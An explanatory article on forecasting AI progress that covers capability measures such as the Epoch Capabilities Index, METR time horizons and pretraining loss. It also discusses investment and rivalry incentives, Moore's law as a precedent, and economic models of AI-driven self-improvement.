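# How to forecast AI progress when incentives are strong and the technology is young

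## What is being forecast and how it is measured

Forecasting AI progress means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do in future, and when. Governments use such forecasts to plan regulation, companies use them to plan investment, and safety researchers use them to judge how much time they have. Most of the work concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. At present these are large language models, which are programs trained on a vast body of text and code. They can write software, solve mathematical problems and carry out long tasks on a computer.

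A system's capability is what it can do, which is separate from how many people use it and how much it earns. A model can become far more capable while most offices work as they did before, and revenue can multiply in a year when the models barely improve.

AI progress is hard to forecast for two reasons. Companies and governments have strong incentives to keep paying for it, which suggests that it will continue. The technology is also so young that nobody has seen how progress in this kind of technology ends.

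### Rate, duration, ceiling, date

"How fast is AI progressing?" can mean at least four things: how quickly capability is growing now (the rate); how long that rate will last (the duration); at what level growth will settle, if it does (the ceiling); and when a given milestone will arrive, such as an AI that can do the whole job of an AI researcher (the date).

Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. A chart of rapid gains this year is evidence about the rate of progress but only weak evidence about the ceiling. Exponential growth must stop somewhere, but it could stop below human ability or far above it. Somebody who expects a slowdown in 2029 can consistently expect automated AI research in 2028. Much of the apparent disagreement about AI comes from people answering different questions on this list.

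*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out four scenarios for what AI systems could do by 2030. It is a working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments. If progress stalls, AI systems quickly do a range of tasks that take people hours, but they are unreliable, make mistakes, and need a lot of prompting and review. If progress slows, they handle clearly defined tasks that take people hours or days. If it continues, they can do many professional computer tasks that might take a person a month, with humans giving only high-level direction. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people at cognitive work and pursue broad strategic goals on their own, though robots mostly still lag behind.

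The paper assigns no probabilities to its four scenarios. It concludes that the evidence cannot rule out any of them. The experts the OECD consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict the rate of progress.

The paper's scenarios are also out of date. The paper used information up to October 2025, and its stalling scenario kept AI at roughly that month's level. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. At least on software tasks, the frontier has already passed the level in the stalling scenario. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the paper described.

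### What goes in

A language model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set by training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of a passage of text. The training procedure compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts every parameter slightly to improve the prediction, repeating this an enormous number of times. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and the training procedure reinforces the behavior that led to good answers or completed tasks.

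This process has four inputs: compute, data, research labour and money. Compute is arithmetic done on specialised chips. More compute allows a model with more parameters, more passes through the predict-and-nudge loop, or both. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. Inference compute is the number used each time somebody runs the finished model, and a model that can use more on a hard question often answers it better. Data is the text, code and practice problems that the model learns from. Research labour produces better methods, such as a more efficient training recipe or a better way to reward good reasoning. Researchers test these ideas by experiment, so their work uses compute too. Money affects a model only through the other three inputs, when somebody spends it on chips, electricity, data or salaries.

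Researchers have found that models improve in a regular way as parameters, data and compute grow together, and they call these regularities scaling laws. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the training compute of frontier models has more than quadrupled every year since 2010, while parameters grew 2.4-fold a year and training data 2.6-fold. The word "law" overstates the certainty of these relationships, which are patterns in past data with partial theoretical support. They describe how well a model predicts text more directly than how useful it is.

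To an outside observer, gains from better methods and data look just like gains from extra compute. A lab that quadruples its compute and makes its methods and data three times as efficient gets the same capability as it would have from twelve times the compute with the old methods and data. The efficiency gain is usually called algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods and data that gives the same capability for less compute.

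Cleaner data may have done more than better training recipes to reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a representative public training recipe and a representative public text dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on many combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from the oldest to the newest data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, while moving from the oldest to the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used about 10<sup>19</sup> operations, far fewer than frontier runs, and some methods help only at large scale, so the split could be different inside a big lab.

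### Three ways to measure what comes out

Inputs are fairly easy to count. Capability is harder, and three measures do most of the work in current debates.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, begins from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score. A single benchmark has a short useful life: models fail nearly all of it at first, and a few years later they pass nearly all of it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index from the research group Epoch AI, stitches many benchmarks into one scale with a technique from school testing that lets examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

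expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−slope × (capability − difficulty)</sup>)

Each model has a capability number, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which determines how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty level. A statistical fit estimates all these numbers together from the models' benchmark scores. When capability equals difficulty, the formula predicts a score of 50%. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its predicted score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

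The unit is arbitrary. Epoch AI set the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and that of GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training.

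The index doesn't measure abilities that no benchmark tests. It overstates the ability of a model whose developer has trained it towards the benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that it can give a low score to a specialised model that is excellent in its own field. Existing scores also shift when new results come in, because the index fits all the results jointly. A subtler weakness is that people write new benchmarks to separate the current models, so the measure changes along with the models.

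The time horizon is a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent is expected to complete with a stated reliability, usually 50%. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a co-author of the method, gives examples of task lengths. Picking out which of several files probably holds a password takes a person seconds. Writing a short script to process a table of data takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. Repairing a neural network with scrambled internal tables takes a machine-learning engineer about eight hours.

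METR has people with suitable expertise attempt the tasks. When several succeed at a task, it takes the geometric mean of their times so that one very slow worker does not dominate the average. When there is no usable human time, METR estimates one. Each model then attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. For each model, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

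When METR gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, it means the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert that long. The model may need much less time than the expert, and it may still fail some ten-minute tasks. METR also publishes a horizon for 80% reliability, which is always shorter.

People quote time horizons more precisely than the evidence allows. METR (2026) estimates that the error is usually about a factor of two in each direction, and larger for recent models because the test is running short of tasks that are hard for them. METR (2026) also roughly estimates that uncertainty about how long humans take on the tasks could make frontier horizons about 30% too long, with a possible range of 0 to 60%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis treating the human times as uncertain.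 The horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. This suggests that time horizons are better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of how capable it is at a given time.

If the horizon doubles roughly every four months, as in METR's recent figures, an error by that factor of 2.3 amounts to about five months of progress. The kind of work matters a lot more. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen, mainly because models' vision is poor. At the same doubling time, that is a lag of around two years.

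Performance on ordinary work may lag by a similar amount. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons projected from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on in-house use of their models. At 80% reliability, the projections were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The comparison tests an extrapolation and not METR's own measurements, so it is less a criticism of METR than of treating a projected horizon as a description of the work a model can do in a real job. Still, the gap is large, and real work is messier than benchmark tasks.

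A horizon is also a poor measure of judgment. METR's tasks lean towards software, where a program can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model, before any reinforcement learning, predicts text it has not seen, rather than how well it performs tasks. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct fragment, averaged over the whole test text, so lower is better. A model that always gives the correct fragment a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39.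 Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. It is 2 for the first model and 4 for the second, as if they were choosing blindly among two or four equally likely fragments.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of the seemingly diverse techniques in AI harness the intelligence that comes from one process, learning to predict. If he is right, loss measures that process more directly than any benchmark does. Loss also has no maximum score for models to reach, and it doesn't require timing how long people take on tasks. Pachocki also published OpenAI's losses for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unseen code. These losses have fallen much faster since early 2026.

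Loss is hard to interpret because a drop of 0.02 doesn't correspond to any fixed change that a user would notice. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, since it is measured only up to the end of pretraining, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, his reply for the rival developer Anthropic. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) highlights the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137, according to the table in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post.

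Losses are even harder to compare between companies because, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, developers split text into fragments differently and test on different data. He also notes that OpenAI's losses hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. The ECI rose from 126 to 153 over the same period, so a reader who saw only the losses would have concluded that OpenAI had made almost no progress.

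### The problem of the vertical axis

Two measures can agree about which model is better and still show very different rates of progress. Suppose a model family succeeds at 50% of a set of tasks this year, 73% next year and 88% the year after. Its progress is slowing if we measure the success rate, which rises by 23 percentage points and then by 15, but steady if we measure the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures), which multiply by about 2.7 each year.

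| Year | Success rate | Gain in percentage points | Odds of success | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 23 | 2.7 to 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 15 | 7.4 to 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 95% | 7 | 20 to 1 | 3 |

The three columns show the same results on different scales. In percentage points, progress is slowing sharply. The odds (successes divided by failures) multiply by 2.7 every year, so they curve upwards on a chart. The natural logarithm of the odds rises by exactly one each year, which makes a straight line.

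The two best-known charts in the field show nearly the same trend on different axes. The ECI uses a log-odds formula, and its frontier has looked like a straight line since 2024. The time horizon, plotted on an ordinary axis, rises ever more steeply. When the ECI came out, Epoch AI estimated that 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. The frontier's rise of 14 points a year therefore implies a doubling roughly every four months, which is close to what METR finds.

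We can't settle which axis is right, because there is no scale on which each step stands for the same amount of capability, as each degree Celsius stands for the same amount of temperature. Epoch AI intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the ECI, but that property comes from the choice of formula, and other formulas could fit the scores too. The time horizon has a similar problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are nearly all equally hard for the models. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold gain.

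The claim "model A is better than model B" holds however the axis is stretched. A sharp corner in a trend also remains, because smooth stretching cannot remove a sudden change of slope. The claim that progress suddenly sped up around September 2024 is of this more reliable kind, although an index that Epoch AI built from WeirdML results alone showed no such corner. (WeirdML gives models five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not aimed at.) Claims about gradual acceleration are much weaker, because smooth stretching can bend a straight line into a curve. Claims about a ceiling need particular care, because any score out of 100 flattens as it nears 100, whether or not the models have stopped improving. A forecast of a date largely avoids the problem if the event is defined precisely.

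### Inside view, outside view

Whatever the measure, forecasters can use the past in two broad ways. An inside view is a forecast built from the causes at work in the case itself. For example, a builder estimating when a family's new kitchen will be ready might list the steps, such as two days to strip the room, a week for pipes and wiring and two weeks for cabinets, and get a total of five weeks. An outside view is a forecast based on how similar cases turned out, and those cases are called its reference class. A neighbour might take the last dozen kitchens on the street as the reference class, learn that most took nine to twelve weeks, and forecast the same for this one.

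The neighbour's figures include delays that nobody foresaw, without anyone having to identify them, whereas the builder's plan leaves them out. But it isn't clear which houses the neighbour should count. If the family's house is a century older than the rest of the street, perhaps only the three oldest houses are comparable, and one of those kitchens took seven months. A narrower reference class resembles the case more closely but has fewer examples, and no rule determines how narrow it should be.

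Forecasters who take the inside view estimate future AI capability from the chips, data and research effort that will produce it. Those who take the outside view look at how other heavily funded technologies fared, or how earlier forecasts about AI turned out. Extending a trend line is somewhere between the two, because it uses the technology's own past as the reference class.

The historical record is short. METR's record begins with GPT-2 in 2019, and OpenAI's published losses begin with GPT-3.5. Epoch AI's comparison of trends excludes everything before 2023 and uses 23 frontier models, the latest from June 2026. Extending that trend to the end of 2030 means projecting about four and a half years ahead from at most three and a half years of data.

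The training method has also changed over those few years. Extending the trend for frontier models without reasoning training to June 2026 gives an ECI of about 144, but Claude Fable 5, released that month, scored 162. The change of method mattered more than the old trend, and nothing in that trend indicated that the change was coming. Another such change could push progress above or below the current trend. Forecasters also have no completed case to check against, because no earlier technology for producing general reasoning by machine has gone from its first successes to a plateau. Every reference class for AI therefore consists of things that only partly resemble it.

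## The view that money and competition will keep progress fast

Many people who expect AI progress to stay fast argue that companies can earn so much from a more capable model, and lose so much by falling behind a rival, that they will keep paying for improvements and work around any obstacles. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have made similar arguments, and they benefit if investors believe them. Some forecasters outside the AI labs agree.

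The most detailed version of this view is Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned. Epoch AI expects the largest training run of 2030 to use about a thousand times as much compute as the largest of 2025. Its researchers examined possible shortages, such as those of data, chips and electricity, and judged that none would clearly prevent this. Their largest doubt was whether investors would keep paying. In a podcast about the next 15 years, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI argue from current trends that people should expect something "wild" by default.

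### The investment loop

When a company releases a better model, more people pay for it, and existing customers give it more of their work. The extra revenue and the hope of more attract investment. The company spends the money on chips and researchers, who make a better model, and the loop starts again. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, writes in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) that "adoption drives revenue, and revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation." In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026), she adds that customers' use of the products helps the company learn what to improve.

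By her figures, OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Revenue and compute rose together, but the figures don't show how much of the compute went into better models and how much went into serving more customers with existing ones. Epoch AI estimates that large developers use 60 to 80% of their compute to run models.

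In *Three Observations* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each tenfold increase in resources therefore raises intelligence by the same amount. Altman argues that the value of each increase grows even faster than its cost, so he sees "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future".

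Suppose three successive models cost $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion. If they bring in $3 billion, $30 billion and $300 billion, each is a good investment. But if income only triples at each step, from $3 billion to $9 billion to $27 billion, the second and third models lose money. So the loop continues only if customers value each step about ten times as much as the last, and Altman gives no measurement showing that they do. The best evidence for his view is that revenue has grown faster than forecasters expected. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies had reached $100 billion by July, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

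Better methods make the condition easier to meet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in early 2025 that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a company that waits a year can take Altman's tenfold step for two and a half times its old budget.

Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that when training gets cheaper, laboratories spend as much as before, or more. If a new method gets a $10 million result for $5 million, he reasoned, they still spend at least $10 million, because a better model is worth so much more to them than a cheap one. Price cuts for customers may have a similar effect. When OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% in July 2026, it argued in *Building abundant intelligence* that cheaper AI makes more work worth giving to AI. Two months earlier, researchers at Epoch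 AI had estimated that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

Investors can also put in money years before any revenue arrives. This funding can keep the loop going through a disappointing year, but if investors lose confidence, the loop could be interrupted while the models are still improving.

### Why rivals keep spending

A laboratory has to keep improving its models to keep profiting from them. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, in 2025 that several companies would soon produce models as good as those then available very cheaply, while several would spend much more on stronger ones. A laboratory that stopped improving its models would then be selling something customers could get elsewhere for very little.

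A small example shows how this can push companies into spending more than any of them would like. Two laboratories, A and B, share a market worth 100 a year. If both hold their spending steady, each earns 50. If only one of them spends an extra 20 on a better model, it wins 80 of the market and keeps 60 after paying for the model, while its rival gets 20. If both spend the extra 20, they split the market evenly again and each keeps 30. (The numbers are only illustrative.)

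| | B holds | B spends more |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | A 50, B 50 | A 20, B 60 |
| A spends more | A 60, B 20 | A 30, B 30 |

A and B are each better off by 10 if they spend, whatever the other does. So both spend, and each ends up with 30 instead of the 50 it would have had if neither had spent. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A truce would help both companies, but each would gain by breaking it, and competition law makes such deals risky.

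The result depends on the cost of the better model. Spending more wins a laboratory an extra 30 of the market whether or not its rival spends, so both would hold if the cost were above 30. The dilemma also disappears if better models enlarge the market enough. If the market grows to 150 when both spend, each keeps 55, and neither would gain from an agreement to hold.

Friar and Altman write as if the market will grow like this, and revenue so far supports them. But in the original table, the laboratories spend to protect their market share, and they would do so even if the new model were only slightly better than the old one. Heavy spending by rivals is therefore weak evidence that large gains in capability are coming.

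### The United States and China

Governments have more than customers to lose. In a hypothetical example, being level is still worth 50 and being ahead 80, but falling behind a military rival is worth −100, and pushing AI development hard subtracts 40 from the payoff.

| | China holds back | China pushes |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | US 50, China 50 | US −100, China 40 |
| US pushes | US 40, China −100 | US 10, China 10 |

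If the United States is confident that China will hold back, it does better by holding back too, with 50 rather than 40. If it expects China to push, it should push too, because 10 is far better than −100. Mutual restraint and an all-out race are both stable here, and the outcome depends on what each government believes about the other. The two governments might stay at 50 if they could check on each other, but without that they might race out of fear, even if neither wanted to.

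Other assumptions make restraint much harder. Amodei has argued that a temporary lead might become a lasting one, because AI can eventually help build better AI. If that raises the value of being ahead from 80 to 150, pushing yields 110 even against a rival that holds back, so restraint is no longer stable.

The rivalry also changes domestic politics. *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of short essays by McGuire, Duffy and colleagues published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, includes two views of the rivalry. Chris McGuire expects the two countries to race for the economic and military advantages of AI, and expects attempts to regulate AI in the United States to struggle if Chinese firms close the gap. Jessica Brandt doubts that "race" is the right word, because a race has a single winner at a single moment, whereas the two countries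 are competing continuously at the frontier, in military adoption and over international standards. If she is right, the −100 is too pessimistic, because a country can trail in one contest and recover in another.

Rivals also try to slow each other down. McGuire credits American controls on chip exports with helping US firms gain a seven-month lead. These controls reduce China's compute, so rivalry doesn't speed up everyone. It probably still speeds up progress at the frontier, since nobody is restricting the leader's chips.

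### When one route slows, money moves to another

Progress can continue after one method stops yielding good returns, as long as companies have another to invest in. According to Amodei, laboratories mainly scaled up pretraining between 2020 and 2023. In 2024 they turned to reinforcement learning that trains a model to reason at length before it answers. Spending on this new stage was so low at first that raising it from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough to produce huge gains.

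Under Altman's logarithmic rule, the same money can bring much more improvement where less has already been spent. Suppose a laboratory has spent $1 billion on pretraining and $1 million on reinforcement learning, and has $100 million left. Putting the remaining money into pretraining would raise total spending there by 10%, while putting it into reinforcement learning would raise the total there about a hundredfold. If a tenfold increase in spending brings the same improvement in both, reinforcement learning gives nearly fifty times as much improvement for the money.

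Recent progress fits this view well. OpenAI's models kept improving between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 even though their pretraining losses hardly changed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence involving more than 100 experts, also found that gains increasingly came from techniques applied after initial training, although more compute in initial training still helped.

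Companies can also trade compute for training a model against compute for running it. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a developer can use ten times as much compute to train a model and a tenth as much to run it, and get the same quality. A developer that uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on running models, for a total of 101, could instead use 10 on each, for a total of 20, with no loss of quality.

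Scarce text is a similar case. Epoch AI estimated that laboratories could use up the public stock of human writing before 2030, perhaps before 2027. But to train its R1 model to reason, the Chinese company DeepSeek generated trillions of tokens (fragments of text) of practice material from tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems. This works best where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI is unsure how widely the benefits will spread, because a model may be unable to generate examples of abilities it lacks altogether.

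Performance can sometimes improve without changes to the model. OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark, from 13.3% to 38.3% only by improving how the surrounding software retained the model's earlier reasoning and managed its context.

In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd predicted that four drivers of progress would keep working through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, extra compute when answering, and the software that lets a model act as an agent. Looking back in October 2026, Todd found that all four still worked and that his capability forecasts had mostly been too low.

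As Amodei acknowledged at the time, reinforcement learning offered large gains for little money because hardly anyone had spent much on it. Once a laboratory has spent billions there too, another $100 million brings as little improvement as it does in pretraining. Substitution can therefore keep progress fast only if researchers keep finding new ways to improve models.

### Induced innovation

According to the economic theory of induced innovation, prices and profits influence what people try to invent, so new routes might appear when people need them. The British economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that when one input becomes expensive relative to others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Where wages are high, for instance, it pays to invent machines that save labour. Daron Acemoglu later added that market size also matters, because an improvement is worth more to its inventor if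 more people will use it.

Laboratories developed machine-made training data as good human text was running short, which fits Hicks's account. The cost of serving customers illustrates Acemoglu's point. OpenAI's engineers, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, cut the cost of serving its models by 20%. A cut of that size saves $2 million a year for a company that spends $10 million on serving and $2 billion for one that spends $10 billion, though finding the improvement may take much the same work. As AI companies grow, smaller and smaller percentage savings become worth looking for.

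DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model that seemed unusually cheap while American export controls were making chips scarce in China. Amodei disputes that scarcity led to the low cost. He argues that DeepSeek had plenty of chips and that its costs were about what the usual yearly improvement would predict. He supports the controls, so he has a reason to play down the possibility that they spurred Chinese companies to cut costs. Still, his argument is a useful warning against crediting scarcity after the fact, because costs were falling everywhere.

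### Moore's law

The best-known precedent for this view is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Physics didn't require this pace, but chipmakers kept it up for decades because buyers wanted each new generation and companies that fell behind lost customers.

The effort behind it did not stay constant. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two factors:

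rate of progress = number of researchers × progress per researcher

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that doubling the density of a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Since the pace of doubling had stayed roughly steady, progress per researcher must have fallen by the same factor. Research productivity also fell sharply in other industries and products the paper examined.

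People who expect AI progress to stay fast emphasize that chip density kept doubling. A commentary from Equitable Growth counts about 25 doublings since the early 1970s, enough to make chips some 32 million times denser. If an 18-fold increase in researchers is spread evenly over those doublings, each one needed only about 12% more people than the one before. A growing industry could afford to keep hiring at that rate for a very long time. The commentary also questions whether ideas got harder to find, because going from 32 million times the original density to 64 million is a far larger job than going from one to two. Treating the two jobs as equal is a choice about the scale of the vertical axis, and charts of AI capability depend on similar choices.

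Sceptics point out that the research workforce had to double roughly every eleven years to hold the pace, which it can't do forever. If the number of researchers had stayed at its early-1970s level, the latest doubling would have taken about 36 years instead of two. On this reading, money postponed the slowdown by paying for the workforce to grow faster than the problems got harder.

Both readings fit the data, and the disagreement is about how long effort can keep growing. That growth looks harder to sustain in AI than it was in chips. Chip research took more than four decades to grow 18-fold, while the cost of training a frontier model grows that much in a little over three years. Epoch AI expects that cost to keep rising two- to threefold a year. The extra spending may be buying much faster progress, but it is also using up the room for further growth much faster.

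Moore's law is also an unusually favorable example. People remember it because it lasted, but other technologies stalled despite strong incentives. Even in chips, one kind of progress ended while density kept doubling. For decades, smaller transistors could also run faster without the chip using more power, a pattern called Dennard scaling, but this stopped in the 2000s. Epoch AI mentions the end of Dennard scaling as a reason progress in AI chips might slow.

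### Incentives can't guarantee that there is anything left to find

A machine that produced more energy than it used would make its inventor very rich. People have tried for centuries to build one and failed, because physics doesn't allow it. Incentives increase effort, and induced innovation explains where that effort goes, but neither can make a discovery possible.

No known law rules out more capable AI, but today's methods could run out of cheap improvements before anyone finds better methods. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned of this early. Increasing a model's computing budget from $10 million to $100 million had raised its success rate at writing programs from about 65% to 75%. On the same trend, a $1 billion model would reach only about 80%, and a $1 trillion model 90%.

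The same CSET summary contains a partial reply, which is that the record scores were already higher than those projections because people had found cleverer ways to use existing models. A projection for one method can be accurate and still underestimate the field's progress, since it leaves out the methods people will turn to next.

Mathematics is a more recent example. In its 2025 report, Epoch AI named proving a substantial new theorem without help as a task on which bigger models had not yet shown much improvement. Todd recounts that by October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. This is good evidence that a current weakness need not be permanent, but weaker evidence that every weakness will be overcome as this one was. Mathematics is unusually well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check many of the answers.

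Epoch AI's researchers are fairly confident that AI will keep improving at tasks where it has already begun to improve, but they say compute trends can't show when AI will match skilled people at every kind of mental work. Bengio and colleagues likewise consider a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration all plausible by 2030.

If progress did stall, the investment loop could make the stall worse. Epoch AI describes a scenario in which investors stop expecting large training runs to pay for themselves, and companies concentrate on selling the models they have at lower cost. Rivalry might keep spending up for a while, as it does in the two-laboratory example. But once companies cut back, they would also have less to spend on looking for a new method that could restart progress.

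## The view that AI will speed up its own development

Companies can hire only as many AI researchers as there are, however much they spend. Some forecasters expect AI to remove this limit by doing the research itself. Each model would be a better researcher than the last, so it would help build the next one sooner. These forecasters expect progress to accelerate, perhaps until years of improvement at today's pace take only a few months.

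*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good wrote that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. That conclusion doesn't follow if improvements get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them.

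People often call this process recursive self-improvement, but they mean different things by the term. In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham write that some use it for any feedback from AI models to better models, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for research with no humans involved. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the note, focuses instead on "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds human researchers or chips. This might not happen even if AI did all the research.

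### More researchers against harder problems

Most of this work starts from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of A ∝ I<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>−β</sup>

A is the quality of AI software, measured by the compute it saves. When A doubles, a developer can train an equally capable model with half the compute. I is research effort. The exponent λ measures the gain from more effort. At λ = 1, doubling effort doubles progress, but at λ = 0.5 it brings only 1.4 times as much, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same effort produces.

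If the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows whenever β is above zero. But suppose the researchers are AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so I rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of I gives:

growth rate of A ∝ A<sup>λ−β</sup>

Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Suppose β = 1 and λ = 1.2. After A doubles, the developer needs about 1.8 times as much effort as before to keep the same pace. It gets twice as much, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. If λ is 0.8 instead, the developer needs 2.4 times as much effort but still gets only twice as much, so the next doubling takes 1.15 times as long.

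These differences add up. If the first doubling takes a year and β = 1:

| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 13.8 months |
| 5th doubling | 6.9 months | 12 months | 20.9 months |
| 10th doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 41.8 months |
| All ten doublings | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20.2 years |

Jones assumed that λ could not exceed 1, since two people working at the same time rarely achieve more than twice as much as one. Acceleration is still possible under this assumption, because it depends only on the gap between λ and β. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, the doubling times are the same as in the λ = 1.2 column.

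Ord describes a scenario that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985, in which AI systems take over the research behind Moore's law and run on the chips they improve. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years. Each doubling would supply 100% more research effort, which looks like far more than chip progress needs. Since the early 1970s, each doubling of chip density has needed well under 20% more researchers than the one before.

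### Why the explosion would end

Ord doubts that anybody in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The equation is meant to describe a period of rapid growth before some limit slows it. That period could still be enormously important if the limit is far above today's level.

One such limit is the time it takes to complete one round of the loop, which Ord calls the generation time. The equation assumes that each improvement helps with the next one immediately, but somebody has to train a model or manufacture a chip first. If a round can never take less than a month, there are at most twelve rounds a year. Each round brings a finite gain, so A can't become infinite. It could still grow faster than exponentially if the gains get bigger from round to round.

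The equation could also underestimate the acceleration. It counts only efficiency gains, which let the same chips run more AI researchers. Developers could also use better methods to make each AI researcher smarter, so Ord regards the efficiency model as something of a lower bound.

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) agree that self-improvement could make growth faster than exponential. They note that in finite systems, obstacles usually bend such growth into an S-curve well before it becomes infinite. They don't know when the obstacles would take effect in AI research, because its automation has only just begun.

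### Has AI reached the threshold?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the feedback from recent data. They assume that the compute needed for a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year, while research effort, including staff and chips for experiments, has tripled each year. If progress was steady, each doubling of A needed about a doubling of effort, which makes λ and β roughly equal and puts the feedback at the threshold.

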